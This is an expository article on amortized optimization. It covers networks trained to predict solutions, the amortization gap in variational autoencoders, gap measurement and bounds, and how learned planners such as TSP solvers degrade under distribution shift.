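# Amortized optimization and the amortization gap in learned planners

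## Networks trained to predict the solutions of optimization problems

Amortized optimization means training a model, usually a neural network, to predict the solutions to a family of similar optimization problems, so that each new one can be solved quickly. Solving an optimization problem means finding the candidate that scores best under some objective, which may be a penalty to minimize or a reward to maximize. This usually takes a long numerical search when done from scratch. A trained network replaces the search with a prediction, and the computation used for training is spread over all the problems it later solves. Statisticians use such networks to fit models quickly. In robotics and game playing, similar networks select actions or estimate how good an action is.

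In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) gives the example of a simulated humanoid robot. Its state consists of 45 numbers (angular positions and velocities), and at each time step its controller must choose 17 torques to apply at the joints. The controller could solve each step from scratch by guessing the torques and adjusting them until their score stops improving. This works, but it discards everything the previous search found, even though the robot's state has barely changed and the best torques probably haven't changed much either. Alternatively, an engineer can train a network in advance on many states to map the 45 numbers directly to 17 torques, so that no search happens while the robot is moving.

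### The solution map

Amos writes the family of problems as

$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y; x).$$

Here $x$ is the problem instance, which specifies which problem in the family to solve. Amos calls it the context. For the robot, $x$ is the current state and the candidate solution $y$ is the torques. The objective $f(y; x)$ gives the cost of using $y$ on instance $x$, and $y^\star(x)$ is the candidate with the lowest cost. The function $y^\star$, which maps each instance to its best solution, is called the solution map. The setup also includes a probability distribution $p(x)$ over the instances that come up, and a model $\hat y_\theta(x)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, meant to approximate $y^\star(x)$.

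A toy case from Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, makes the idea concrete. Let the objective be

$$f(y; x) = \log\{(3-x)^2 + 100\,(y - x^2)^2 + 1\}.$$

Given $x = 1.5$, a numerical solver would try values of $y$ and settle near 2.25. Given $x = 2$, it would start again and settle near 4. The solver is unnecessary here because $y$ appears only in the squared term, which is zero when $y = x^2$, so this formula solves every problem in the family. Realistic problems rarely have such a formula, and the network is used in its place.

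Zammit-Mangion and colleagues also point out that because the solution map has the lowest cost on every instance, it has the lowest average cost under any distribution $p(x)$ that gives every instance some weight. One can therefore search for the map by minimizing average cost over sampled problems. The choice of $p(x)$ doesn't change the answer in principle, but it matters a lot in practice, because a network of limited size trained on a limited sample tends to fit the solution map well where training instances were common and badly where they were rare.

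### Fully amortized and semi-amortized models

Amos's main distinction is whether a model can access the objective $f$ at run time. A *fully amortized* model maps the instance to a solution without accessing $f$, while a *semi-amortized* model accesses $f$ as it computes its answer, typically over several steps.

The humanoid's network is fully amortized. It maps the state directly to torques without scoring any set of torques, so any influence the objective has on its output comes from training.

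The simplest semi-amortized model is ordinary gradient descent from a learned starting point. Training supplies the initial guess $\hat y^0$, and the model then takes $K$ steps downhill on the objective for the instance at hand:

$$\hat y^{t} = \hat y^{t-1} - \alpha \nabla_y f(\hat y^{t-1}; x), \qquad t = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of a step. A good starting point makes a small $K$ enough. More ambitious versions learn the step as well: a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) receives the gradient and outputs the next move. A system of that kind is a learned optimizer.

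Semi-amortized models are harder to train because training differentiates through all $K$ steps, which involves second derivatives of the objective and uses more memory with each step. Amos reports that most methods stop at tens of steps, on problems where solving from scratch can take 100,000 iterations or more. Fully amortized models avoid these difficulties, and Amos finds that they work best when the solution map is predictable, the solution has at most a few thousand dimensions, and the range of instances is not too wide.

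Outside those conditions, one-shot prediction can be a poor substitute for optimization. *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) compared fully amortized and semi-amortized networks (Amos's terms) on a joint optimization problem. A semi-amortized network trained end to end reached an objective value of 24.43 (lower is better) after ten iterations, the most that fit in GPU memory. Training one iteration at a time and then fine-tuning lowered the value to 23.84. The fully amortized network did substantially worse than both, and the paper concludes that one-shot prediction is the wrong kind of approximation for that problem.

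### Two ways to train

Either kind of model can learn in either of two ways. *Regression* needs a supply of solved problems, and pulls the model's output toward the known solution:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, \| y^\star(x) - \hat y_\theta(x) \|^2.$$

*Objective-based* training needs no solutions. It scores the model's own output and adjusts $\theta$ to improve the score:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)} \, f(\hat y_\theta(x); x).$$

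Regression requires solving the training problems offline first, which *Parametric Nonconvex Optimization via Convex Surrogates* (2026) notes can take a lot of computation, especially for nonconvex problems with several parameters. Training then never has to evaluate $f$, which helps when each evaluation means running a simulator or a physical robot. However, regression penalizes distance from the solution and ignores how much an error worsens the objective. Two errors of equal size get the same penalty, even if one is harmless and the other makes the robot fall. Regression also works poorly when a problem has several equally good solutions. If steering left and steering right around an obstacle are equally good, the prediction with the smallest squared error is halfway between them, toward the obstacle.

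Objective-based training handles ties well, since any of the tied solutions scores well. But it must evaluate $f$ constantly, usually needs the gradient of $f$ too, and can get stuck at a solution that beats its neighbors but is far from the best. *Cheap Thrills* (2026) describes the same trade-off, noting that solver labels give a stable, low-noise training signal, while label-free training removes the dependence of training computation on solver computation.

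Objective-based training uses $f$ directly, while regression uses it indirectly through the solver's answers. With either method, a fully amortized model does not use $f$ after training ends.

### The encoder of a variational autoencoder

Much of the theory developed around one application, the variational autoencoder, introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013). This is a pair of networks that learns to generate data such as images. Each image is assumed to come from a short hidden code, a list of numbers, which a network called the decoder turns into the image. Training the decoder requires knowing which codes could plausibly have produced each training image. Computing this exactly is infeasible, so the method approximates it with a simple distribution over codes, typically a Gaussian (bell curve) with some mean and spread.

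Choosing the mean and spread is an optimization problem, and every image poses its own. The score is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(\lambda; x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\lambda}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\lambda \,\|\, p(z)).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $z$ is a code, and $\lambda$ is the mean and spread of the Gaussian $q_\lambda$. The first term is high when codes drawn from the Gaussian let the decoder reconstruct the image. The second subtracts a penalty that grows as the Gaussian departs from $p(z)$, the distribution of codes assumed before seeing any image. Kingma and Welling's second network, the encoder, takes an image and outputs $\lambda$ in one pass, so training doesn't need a compute-intensive iterative procedure for every image. In Amos's template, the instance is the image, the candidate solution is $\lambda$, the objective to minimize is the negated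 ELBO, and the encoder is a fully amortized model with objective-based training.

Amos compared the encoder of a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with Adam, a widely used gradient-based optimizer. On a batch of 1,024 images, the encoder took 0.4 milliseconds. Adam, starting from scratch and running for 2,000 steps, took 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality. Amos reports a speedup of 25,000 times (the rounded times give 20,000). The speedup matters because training the decoder requires a new batch of solutions at every iteration. Over a million iterations, computing these solutions would take about three months with Adam and less than seven minutes with the encoder.

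Most applications gain less than that. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues say that networks that estimate the parameters of statistical models are typically at least a hundred times faster. They also describe an application that clearly needs the speedup. A NASA satellite takes about a million light-spectrum measurements a day, and estimating carbon dioxide from each one requires a separate optimization.

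These comparisons leave out training, which Amos says often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have. Amortization therefore saves computation only if the trained network is used on enough further problems. Amos also writes that amortized methods typically cannot match the accuracy of standard solvers. The resulting shortfall against the best solution available for an instance is called the amortization gap.

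### Policies, value functions and planners

Reinforcement learning fits the same template. A system acts in an environment step by step, and a *reward* function $r$ assigns a number to each action in each state. A *policy* is a rule or network that takes a situation to an action, or to a distribution over actions. A *value function* predicts the total future reward from a state, given a reward function and a policy. Its close relative, the action value, does the same for a state and an action together:

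$$Q^\pi(x, u) = r(x, u) + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,[V^\pi(x')].$$

The value of taking action $u$ in state $x$ is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state $x'$, if the policy $\pi$ chooses every action from then on. The superscripts show that a value function belongs to a particular policy and reward. Changing either one generally changes the correct values.

Given $Q$, the best action in state $x$ is the one that maximizes $Q(x, u)$. The objective is therefore the negated action value, $f(u; x) = -Q(x, u)$, and a policy network is a fully amortized model that predicts the maximizing action. Both ways of training appear here under other names. Behavioral cloning is regression onto the actions of an expert, human or machine. Methods based on the deterministic policy gradient are objective-based because they adjust the policy so that its actions have higher values under $Q$, while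 a second network learns $Q$ from experience. Amos cautions that behavioral cloning fits this template only if we assume the expert was pursuing some objective, which the trainer does not need to know and may never find out.

On the humanoid, Amos found that a trained policy picked actions about 1,000 times faster than Adam could find them by maximizing $Q$ from scratch. This result needs more careful interpretation than the MNIST one because $Q$ was itself a trained network with errors. Thoroughly optimizing an inaccurate $Q$ tends to find actions with high predicted value but poor actual results. Amos notes that a seemingly better optimizer can therefore produce a worse policy on the real system. A small amortization gap under a learned objective is evidence of a good policy only to the extent that the objective is accurate.

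A *planner* compares possible courses of action by their predicted consequences before acting. In model predictive control, a standard method in robotics, the planner uses a model of the robot's dynamics to find a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the new state. *Search* is the systematic examination of candidates, which in chess are moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. Planning is often combined with amortization. A policy network can supply a *proposal*, a learned distribution over actions from which the planner draws its candidates, and a value function can estimate what happens beyond the planner's horizon. In such a system, the planner evaluates the objective at run time, while the policy network and value function use only what they learned in training.

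### Where the word comes from

"Amortization" is an accounting term for gradually writing off the initial cost of an asset. It came into machine learning through probabilistic inference, which means working out the probable hidden causes of observations. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) wrote that humans and robots are in "the setting of amortized inference", where they face many similar inference problems and can shift part of the work into shared precomputation. Their algorithm learned from earlier inferences to guess the hidden causes of new observations, then accepted or rejected each guess using a test based on the original probability model. By Amos's later definitions, this looks more semi-amortized than fully amortized, since the original model still filters the guesses at run time.

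A year later Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, looked for the same kind of reuse in people. They observed that most inference algorithms are "memoryless", so answering the same question twice takes as much work as answering two different ones. They told 146 subjects about an army in which each officer would defect with probability 0.7 if their superior had defected and 0.3 if not. The subjects then judged whether particular officers had defected. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, the subjects' answers to the harder question correlated with what their earlier answers implied (a correlation of 0.28). The relationship disappeared when the order was reversed. The correlation is modest, but it suggests that errors in an answer carry over when people reuse it.

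The term reached neural networks the same year, when Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, described their encoder as a form of amortized inference and credited Gershman and Goodman. Kingma and Welling had independently built the same kind of encoder without using the term, which they adopted later in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019). Reinforcement learning researchers had also been training policies for years without calling it amortization, and Amos wrote partly to show that researchers in these separate areas had been doing the same thing.

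### When the problem changes after training

The discussion so far assumes that a network meets the same kind of problem in use as in training, but often it does not. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later receives. In Amos's formulation, this is an *instance shift*, a change in $p(x)$ with the objective held fixed. For example, a humanoid trained only on running might end up flat on its back. The network may then output poor torques, but Amos points out that such failures are detectable. Anyone who still has the objective can use it to score the network's output and pass the bad cases to a slower solver.

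The objective can also change after training, which is called an *objective shift*. For example, a network may have learned to make the humanoid run forward, but its operators now want the humanoid to stand still. The same 45 numbers describe the robot's state, but the best torques for that state are different, and a fully amortized policy receives no input that reflects the change. A semi-amortized model or a planner can receive the new objective, but its starting guesses, proposals and value estimates still come from training on the old one.

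## The amortization gap and how it is measured

A network can miss the best solution even when the instances and objective have not changed since training. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud introduced the term "amortization gap" for this shortfall in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). They measured it by comparing the encoder's output for each image with the solution an optimizer finds for that image alone.

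### Two reasons an encoder falls short

The encoder maps an image $x$ to a Gaussian $q$ over codes, and the ELBO scores that Gaussian. This score has a ceiling. For any code $z$, the rules of probability give $p(x) = p(x, z)/p(z \mid x)$, where $p(z \mid x)$ is the *posterior*, the exact distribution over codes given the image. Taking logarithms, averaging over codes drawn from $q$, and adding and subtracting $\log q(z)$ gives

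$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\right]}_{\mathrm{ELBO}(q)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z \mid x)}\right]}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x))}.$$

The first term is the same ELBO as before, with $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$ written as $p(x,z)$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals the posterior. So the ELBO can never exceed $\log p(x)$, the log evidence, which is why it is called the "evidence lower bound". The difference between $\log p(x)$ and the ELBO is the *inference gap*.

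The posterior may not be Gaussian. It might have two peaks, for example, and then even the best Gaussian, $q^*$, scores below $\log p(x)$. The encoder may also output some Gaussian other than $q^*$. Adding and subtracting $\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)$ separates these two errors:

$$\log p(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q^*)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{ELBO}(q^*) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q)}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

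The approximation gap arises because the allowed family of distributions is too narrow, so it would remain even if an optimizer handled every image separately. The amortization gap comes from using one shared network for all the images.

For example, on MNIST digits Cremer and colleagues estimated an average $\log p(x)$ of −89.80. The lower bound on $\log p(x)$ averaged −91.23 with the best Gaussians and −92.57 with the encoder's Gaussians. The approximation gap is therefore 1.43 nats and the amortization gap 1.34 nats. A *nat* is the unit of log-probability when using natural logarithms, so a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

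### The general definition

The same comparison works for any amortized model. With $f$ as the cost, as before, and $\mathcal{Y}$ as the set of solutions of the allowed form, the amortization gap on instance $x$ is

$$\mathrm{gap}(x) = f(\hat y_\theta(x); x) - \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} f(y; x).$$

For the variational autoencoder, $f$ is the negated ELBO and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of Gaussians. The gap is nonnegative if the network's outputs belong to $\mathcal{Y}$. Averaging it over $p(x)$ gives one number for the whole network.

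*Regret* is how far a solution falls short of the best possible solution of any form, under a stated objective. The encoder's regret is the whole inference gap, since the best possible distribution is the posterior. For the humanoid robot, any combination of torques that the motors can produce is an allowed solution, so there is no approximation gap and regret equals the amortization gap.

Both quantities depend on the objective $f$. If $f$ changes, a network's gap can go from near zero to large even though its outputs stay the same.

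### Measuring the gap

The network's score is easy to compute by running the network and evaluating $f$, but finding the best allowed score requires solving each instance separately, which amortization was meant to avoid.

Cremer and colleagues kept the trained decoder fixed and optimized a separate mean and variance for each image. They started from a mean of zero and a variance of one, then used Adam to raise the ELBO. The ELBO is an average over random codes, so they drew 100 codes per evaluation to reduce the noise. Every 100 steps they averaged the last 100 ELBO values, and they stopped after ten checks in a row failed to improve on the best average so far. They then scored the encoder's Gaussian and the optimized one with 5,000 codes each and took the difference. The procedure took enough computation that they used only 1,000 images from each of the two simpler datasets and 100 from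 the hardest.

Measuring the approximation gap also requires $\log p(x)$, which nobody can compute exactly for these models. They calculated two lower bounds on it and kept the higher. To check one of the estimators, they ran it on simulated images and compared the result with an upper bound. The two bounds agreed to within 0.1 nats for the simpler datasets and 1 nat for the hardest. Errors in the estimate of $\log p(x)$ affect only the approximation gap, because the amortization gap is a difference between two ELBOs and $\log p(x)$ cancels out.

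### Results on three image datasets

Besides MNIST, Cremer and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing) and 3-bit CIFAR (small color photographs with each color channel reduced to one bit per pixel). On each dataset they trained one model with *factorized* Gaussians, which treat the numbers in a code as independent, and another with a more flexible family of distributions, made by passing Gaussian samples through learned transformations.

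| Dataset | Allowed family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Factorized Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Factorized Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Factorized Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

With factorized Gaussians, amortization accounts for about half of the inference gap on MNIST and 72% on 3-bit CIFAR. The amortization gap is larger in nats on 3-bit CIFAR partly because each image has 3,072 binary values, compared with 784 for MNIST, but it is also about seven times larger per binary value. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) also describes the amortization gap as often the larger part of the inference gap.

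All these figures come from training images. The encoder was trained on each of these images many times and still did worse than an optimizer run on each one separately. An amortization gap therefore exists even without any shift in the instances or the objective.

The small approximation gaps are harder to interpret, because the decoder trains alongside the encoder and can adapt to its limitations. On MNIST, the best Gaussian scored only 0.43 nats below the best flexible distribution when the decoder had trained with factorized Gaussians, but 23 nats below when it had trained with the flexible family. The first decoder had apparently learned to produce posteriors that Gaussians fit well. Training the decoder changes the objective, whereas the rules of chess stay fixed, so the balance between the two gaps in variational autoencoders may not carry over to other amortized systems.

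### Where the gap comes from

An amortization gap can arise because the network is too small or too rigid to represent the solution map. When Cremer and colleagues widened the encoder's hidden layers from 200 units to 500, the gap for factorized Gaussians fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST and from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST. Each encoder trained with its own decoder, so differences between the decoders may have affected the comparison. In a more controlled experiment, they kept one MNIST decoder fixed and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. With factorized Gaussians, the approximation gap was 1.91 nats and the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. Giving the same encoder a more flexible family of distributions cut the amortization gap to about 13 nats, because the family's learned transformations also added capacity to the encoder. Some improvements that researchers credit to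 more expressive distributions may come from this extra capacity.

A *sparse autoencoder* describes each input, often the internal activity of another network, as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, must have a nonzero amortization gap even when a separate optimization could recover the right features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that, in general, the gap vanishes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

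Changing the architecture can reduce the gap more than adding units. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that summarize a set of $n$ data points by averaging their features. In a simple case, one component of the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If the network also averages products of features, it keeps the information it needs about variance, and that component shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026), Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues used a second network to adjust the encoder for each input, which reduced the gap on synthetic data with a known posterior.

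Increasing a network's capacity cannot close the gap if its input lacks information that the solution depends on. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, give the example of a hidden Markov model, in which a chain of hidden states produces a sequence of observations. The best estimate of each state depends on observations before and after it. Two time steps with identical observations can therefore have different best estimates, but a network given only the current observation must produce the same estimate for both. In a simpler time series, where each state depends only on the previous observation, a network with 20 units per layer could not close the gap from the current observation alone, but one with four units per layer closed it when also given the previous observation.

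Margossian and Blei also show that the gap can be closed when each observation has its own hidden variable and these variables are linked only through shared parameters. In that case, a single function can map every observation to the solution that separate optimization would find. On 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, networks with at least 64 units per layer eventually matched separate optimization.

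Even when a network can represent the solution map, training may not find it. In one of Margossian and Blei's experiments, some runs had not converged after 20,000 iterations, while others from different random starting points reached the optimum. Training a variational autoencoder's encoder is also difficult because its target moves whenever the decoder changes. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, analyze this problem for models of how patients respond to drugs. They call the shortfall due to incomplete training the *optimization gap* and reserve "amortization gap" for the shortfall of the best encoder the architecture allows. Cremer and colleagues measure the sum of the two.

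**Failure to generalize.** An encoder may do well on its training images and worse on new ones from the same distribution. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, isolated this failure by keeping a trained decoder fixed and retraining the encoder on the test images. As the original training went on, the test score got worse with the ordinary encoder but stayed almost constant with the retrained one, so most of the overfitting was in the encoder. Cremer and colleagues had already found, using held-out Fashion-MNIST images, that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model they tried.

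Retraining on test data helps diagnose the problem but is rarely a practical fix. Zhang and colleagues instead trained the encoder on an equal mix of real images and images generated by the decoder, which can supply as many new problem instances as needed. On binary MNIST, this reduced the test loss from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel, or about 10 bits (7 nats) per image, without changing the decoder. This reduction alone is several times the 1.34 nats that Cremer and colleagues measured on training images, though the networks differ. In a related compression experiment, seven optimization steps per image gave the same improvement as the training method but more than doubled the compression time.

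### What makes estimates unreliable

The accuracy of the measured gap depends on the optimizer used for comparison. If the optimizer stops early or settles in a poor local optimum, its score will be below the best allowed score, and the gap will look smaller than it is, or even negative. One safeguard is to run the optimizer again from the network's answer and keep the better result.

To test for a gap with less computation, Margossian and Blei suggest optimizing each instance for a few steps after training and checking whether the score improves. An improvement shows that the network had not reached the best solution, but it doesn't show why. The network might lack capacity, or training might have stopped at a local optimum. They warn that on difficult, high-dimensional problems the score may take many steps to improve, so the test can miss a gap.

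Zhang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. They treat the encoder retrained on test images as optimal, but it is still one network shared across images, so their estimate leaves out any shortfall it has in common with the original encoder.

A learned objective causes a different problem, because the measured gap includes any errors in the value network that the optimizer exploits, as it could with the humanoid's. To avoid this in the humanoid comparison, Amos clamped the scores so that the expert's action received the maximum. An action that exploited errors in the value network would then have looked no better than the expert's. Clamping simplifies the speed comparison, but the comparison then cannot show how much such errors matter.

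A small gap also does not guarantee that the solution itself is accurate. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the encoder's output and the best output. Rohleff and Schropp show that, close to the optimum,

$$\frac{K_{\min}}{2}\,\delta^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{ELBO}(q^*) - \mathrm{ELBO}(q) \;\le\; \frac{K_{\max}}{2}\,\delta^2,$$

where $K_{\min}$ and $K_{\max}$ bound how sharply the objective curves. Because the distance is squared, cutting the gap by a factor of 100 may reduce the error in the solution only by a factor of 10. If the objective is nearly flat in some direction, the solution can be far off while the gap stays small. This matters whenever someone uses the solution for another purpose, such as estimating a patient's response to a drug.

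### Restricting the encoder on purpose

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) argue in *Amortized Inference Regularization* that making the encoder more powerful, the obvious response to an amortization gap, can be a mistake. They restricted the encoder so that similar images had to receive similar distributions over codes. One method added random noise to the encoder's input during training, and another limited the size of its weights.

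At half strength, the noise method lowered the average negative log-likelihood on MNIST test images from 86.93 to 86.46 nats (lower is better) and the inference gap from 8.54 to 6.34. On Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines, the gap fell from 28.90 to 23.40. On OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters, the likelihood improved but the gap rose from 12.03 to 12.56. Enlarging the encoder raised the MNIST test gap to 11.32 and worsened the negative log-likelihood to 87.43.

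It isn't surprising that a smoother encoder generalizes better. The improvement in likelihood is more interesting, because likelihood depends only on the decoder, and Shu and colleagues had restricted only the encoder. They explain it by writing the training objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\left\{\mathbb{E}_x[\log p_\theta(x)] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z \mid x)\big)\right]\right\}.$$

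$\theta$ stands for the decoder's parameters, $f$ for an encoder, and $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of allowed encoders. The second term is the inference gap of the best allowed encoder, and it penalizes the decoder. A decoder that memorizes individual training images tends to need a complex encoder, so restricting the encoder discourages memorization. Too much restriction causes underfitting. Shu and colleagues chose datasets small enough for overfitting to be a problem, and the benefit of restricting the encoder may well be smaller with more data.

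Whether the amortization gap is a defect depends on the objective and on which problems are used to measure the gap. If the objective is fixed and accurate, any gap on the problem being solved is a loss by definition. A gap on training problems can be worth accepting if it comes from a restriction that makes the network better on new ones. When the objective is learned together with the network, as in a variational autoencoder, forcing the training gap toward zero can make the objective itself worse.

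## How the gap changes when the problem instances change

The gaps in the previous section are for instances drawn from the training distribution. An instance shift doesn't change the best solution to any instance, but the network receives many instances that were rare or absent in training. For example, a delivery company that served evenly spread addresses might start serving a few dense towns.

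### A bound for smooth objectives

If the objective is smooth, a short calculation limits how fast the gap can grow. Smooth here means that the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two candidate solutions. It follows that

$$f(\hat y; x) \le f(y^\star; x) + \nabla_y f(y^\star; x)^\top (\hat y - y^\star) + \frac{L}{2}\|\hat y - y^\star\|^2.$$

At a minimum in the interior of the allowed set, the gradient is zero and the middle term disappears. This leaves a bound of the same form as Rohleff and Schropp's upper bound for the ELBO:

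$$\mathrm{gap}(x) \le \frac{L}{2}\,\|\hat y_\theta(x) - y^\star(x)\|^2.$$

If the best solution lies on the edge of the allowed set, as when a motor is at its torque limit, the gradient there may not be zero. The gap can then grow in proportion to the distance between the predicted solution and the best one, rather than with its square, so small errors can produce a larger gap.

The next step relates this distance to the training data. Let $x_0$ be the training instance nearest to $x$, let $d$ be the distance between them, and let $\epsilon$ be the network's error at $x_0$. Suppose the network's output changes by at most $a$ per unit of distance between instances, and the true solution by at most $b$. Moving from $\hat y_\theta(x)$ to $\hat y_\theta(x_0)$, then to $y^\star(x_0)$, and finally to $y^\star(x)$ covers a distance of at most $ad + \epsilon + bd$. Therefore

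$$\mathrm{gap}(x) \le \frac{L}{2}\,\big(\epsilon + (a+b)\,d\big)^2.$$

With $L = 2$, $a + b = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 0.01 at the training instance and 1.21 one unit away. Halving $\epsilon$ through better training cuts the first bound to 0.0025 but lowers the second only to about 1.10. Far from the training data, the bound depends almost entirely on $a$, $b$ and $d$, which the training error does not measure.

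The bound can also be very loose, so a large bound doesn't show that a network will fail. In the earlier toy problem the solution map was $y^\star = x^2$. Suppose a network matches it perfectly up to $x = 2$ and then continues in a straight line with slope 4. At $x = 3$ it outputs 8 instead of 9, an error of 1. Between 2 and 3 the true solution changes at a rate of up to 6, so the bound on the error at $x = 3$ is $4 + 6 = 10$. The bound is this large because it covers the case where the network and the solution map move in opposite directions, while here both increase at slightly different rates.

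*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* applies similar reasoning to average errors.

In this 2025 paper, the error after a shift is at most the sum of the training error, the learner's rate of change times how far the inputs have moved, and a term for any change in how the correct answers depend on the inputs.

Covering a region densely enough to keep $d$ small can take a great many training instances. Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, studied a simple system that stores solved instances, copies the solution of the nearest one, and then takes $K$ gradient steps. With $K = 0$ it is fully amortized. For strongly convex objectives, which curve upward in every direction by at least a fixed amount, they bound the number of stored solutions $M$ needed to keep the gap below a tolerance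 $\tau$ on every instance. Up to constants,

$$\left(\frac{\rho^K}{\sqrt{\tau}}\right)^{p} \lesssim M \lesssim \left(\frac{\rho^K}{\tau}\right)^{p},$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters that specify an instance and $\rho < 1$ reflects how quickly gradient descent converges. With ten parameters, halving the tolerance multiplies the lower bound by 32 and the upper bound by 1,024. Each gradient step at run time reduces the requirement. A trained network can need fewer examples than this if the solution map follows a pattern that it can learn, but its accuracy outside the training region then depends on whether the pattern continues there.

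### Where the solution map jumps

The bound assumes that nearby instances have nearby solutions, which is often false. In the earlier example of steering around an obstacle, moving the obstacle by a centimeter can switch the best route from one side to the other, so no finite $b$ exists. A network whose output varies continuously must also output the routes in between, including one that hits the obstacle, so its gap can be large on an instance that lies between two close training instances.

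Copying a neighbor's solution avoids this problem. Suppose the cost of any fixed solution changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance between instances, an assumption that Pan and colleagues also make. Then

$$f(y^\star(x_0); x) \le f(y^\star(x_0); x_0) + cd \le f(y^\star(x); x_0) + cd \le f(y^\star(x); x) + 2cd.$$

The middle inequality holds because $y^\star(x_0)$ is the best solution for $x_0$. The copied solution's objective value is therefore at most $2cd$ higher than the best one. This bound holds even across a jump, because the two routes are nearly tied where the best route switches. The guarantee for copying still weakens as $d$ grows. A network that samples one complete solution can also avoid blending the two routes.

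### Training gains that do not carry over

A larger network can reduce its error on familiar instances without improving on unfamiliar ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with sparse autoencoders. In its smallest example, the encoder must recover three hidden quantities, at most two of them nonzero, from two observed numbers that mix them. The training data contained mixtures of the first and second quantities and of the second and third, while the test data contained mixtures of the first and third.

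After the researchers added a 256-unit layer, the encoder recovered the familiar mixtures almost perfectly but got every new mixture wrong, because it attributed each one to a combination from the training data. Sparse coding, which solves a separate optimization problem for each input, recovered all three quantities up to a change of scale.

The geometry suggests why. Each pair of quantities fills its own sector of the observation plane, and the correct solution has a different linear formula in each sector. The solution map changes slope at the sector boundaries but is continuous, so the smoothness bound applies. That bound still allows large errors deep inside the third sector, where the encoder had no training data.

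Larger experiments complicate the result. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used 100 hidden quantities, with 10 active at a time, and increased the training set from 100 to 100,000 examples. Two kinds of sparse autoencoder leveled off at a correlation of about 0.35 to 0.45 with the true quantities, even on familiar combinations, and a third kind got worse. An iterative solver that learned its own dictionary of features reached about 0.98 with only 1,000 examples. But when the researchers replaced an autoencoder's encoder with an iterative solver and kept its dictionary, the scores barely improved.

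Much of the failure in these larger experiments came from a badly learned dictionary. The dictionary is part of the objective, so solving each problem separately could not fix this. With the true dictionary, the iterative solver's solutions gave about 97% accuracy on a classification task with unseen combinations, even with 10,000 hidden quantities. In the small example, near-perfect recovery of familiar mixtures suggests that the learned dictionary was adequate, so that example is better evidence about the encoder itself.

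Networks trained on routing problems show a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar instances, and they perform well on the familiar kind. Bae (2026), in *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain*, tested three pretrained networks on the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, in this case 100. Each network builds tours one city at a time with some randomness, and the solver keeps the shortest of many. This selection uses the objective, but the network generates every candidate.

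Bae measured how much longer the three learned planners' tours were than those of LKH-3, a strong conventional solver, first on uniformly scattered cities and then on cities in four tight clusters. None of the three had trained on clustered cities.

| Network | Excess length, uniform cities | Excess length, clustered cities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Model | 1.11% | 38.63% | 34.8 |
| SymNCO | 0.87% | 23.79% | 27.4 |
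| POMO | 7.16% | 17.36% | 2.4 |

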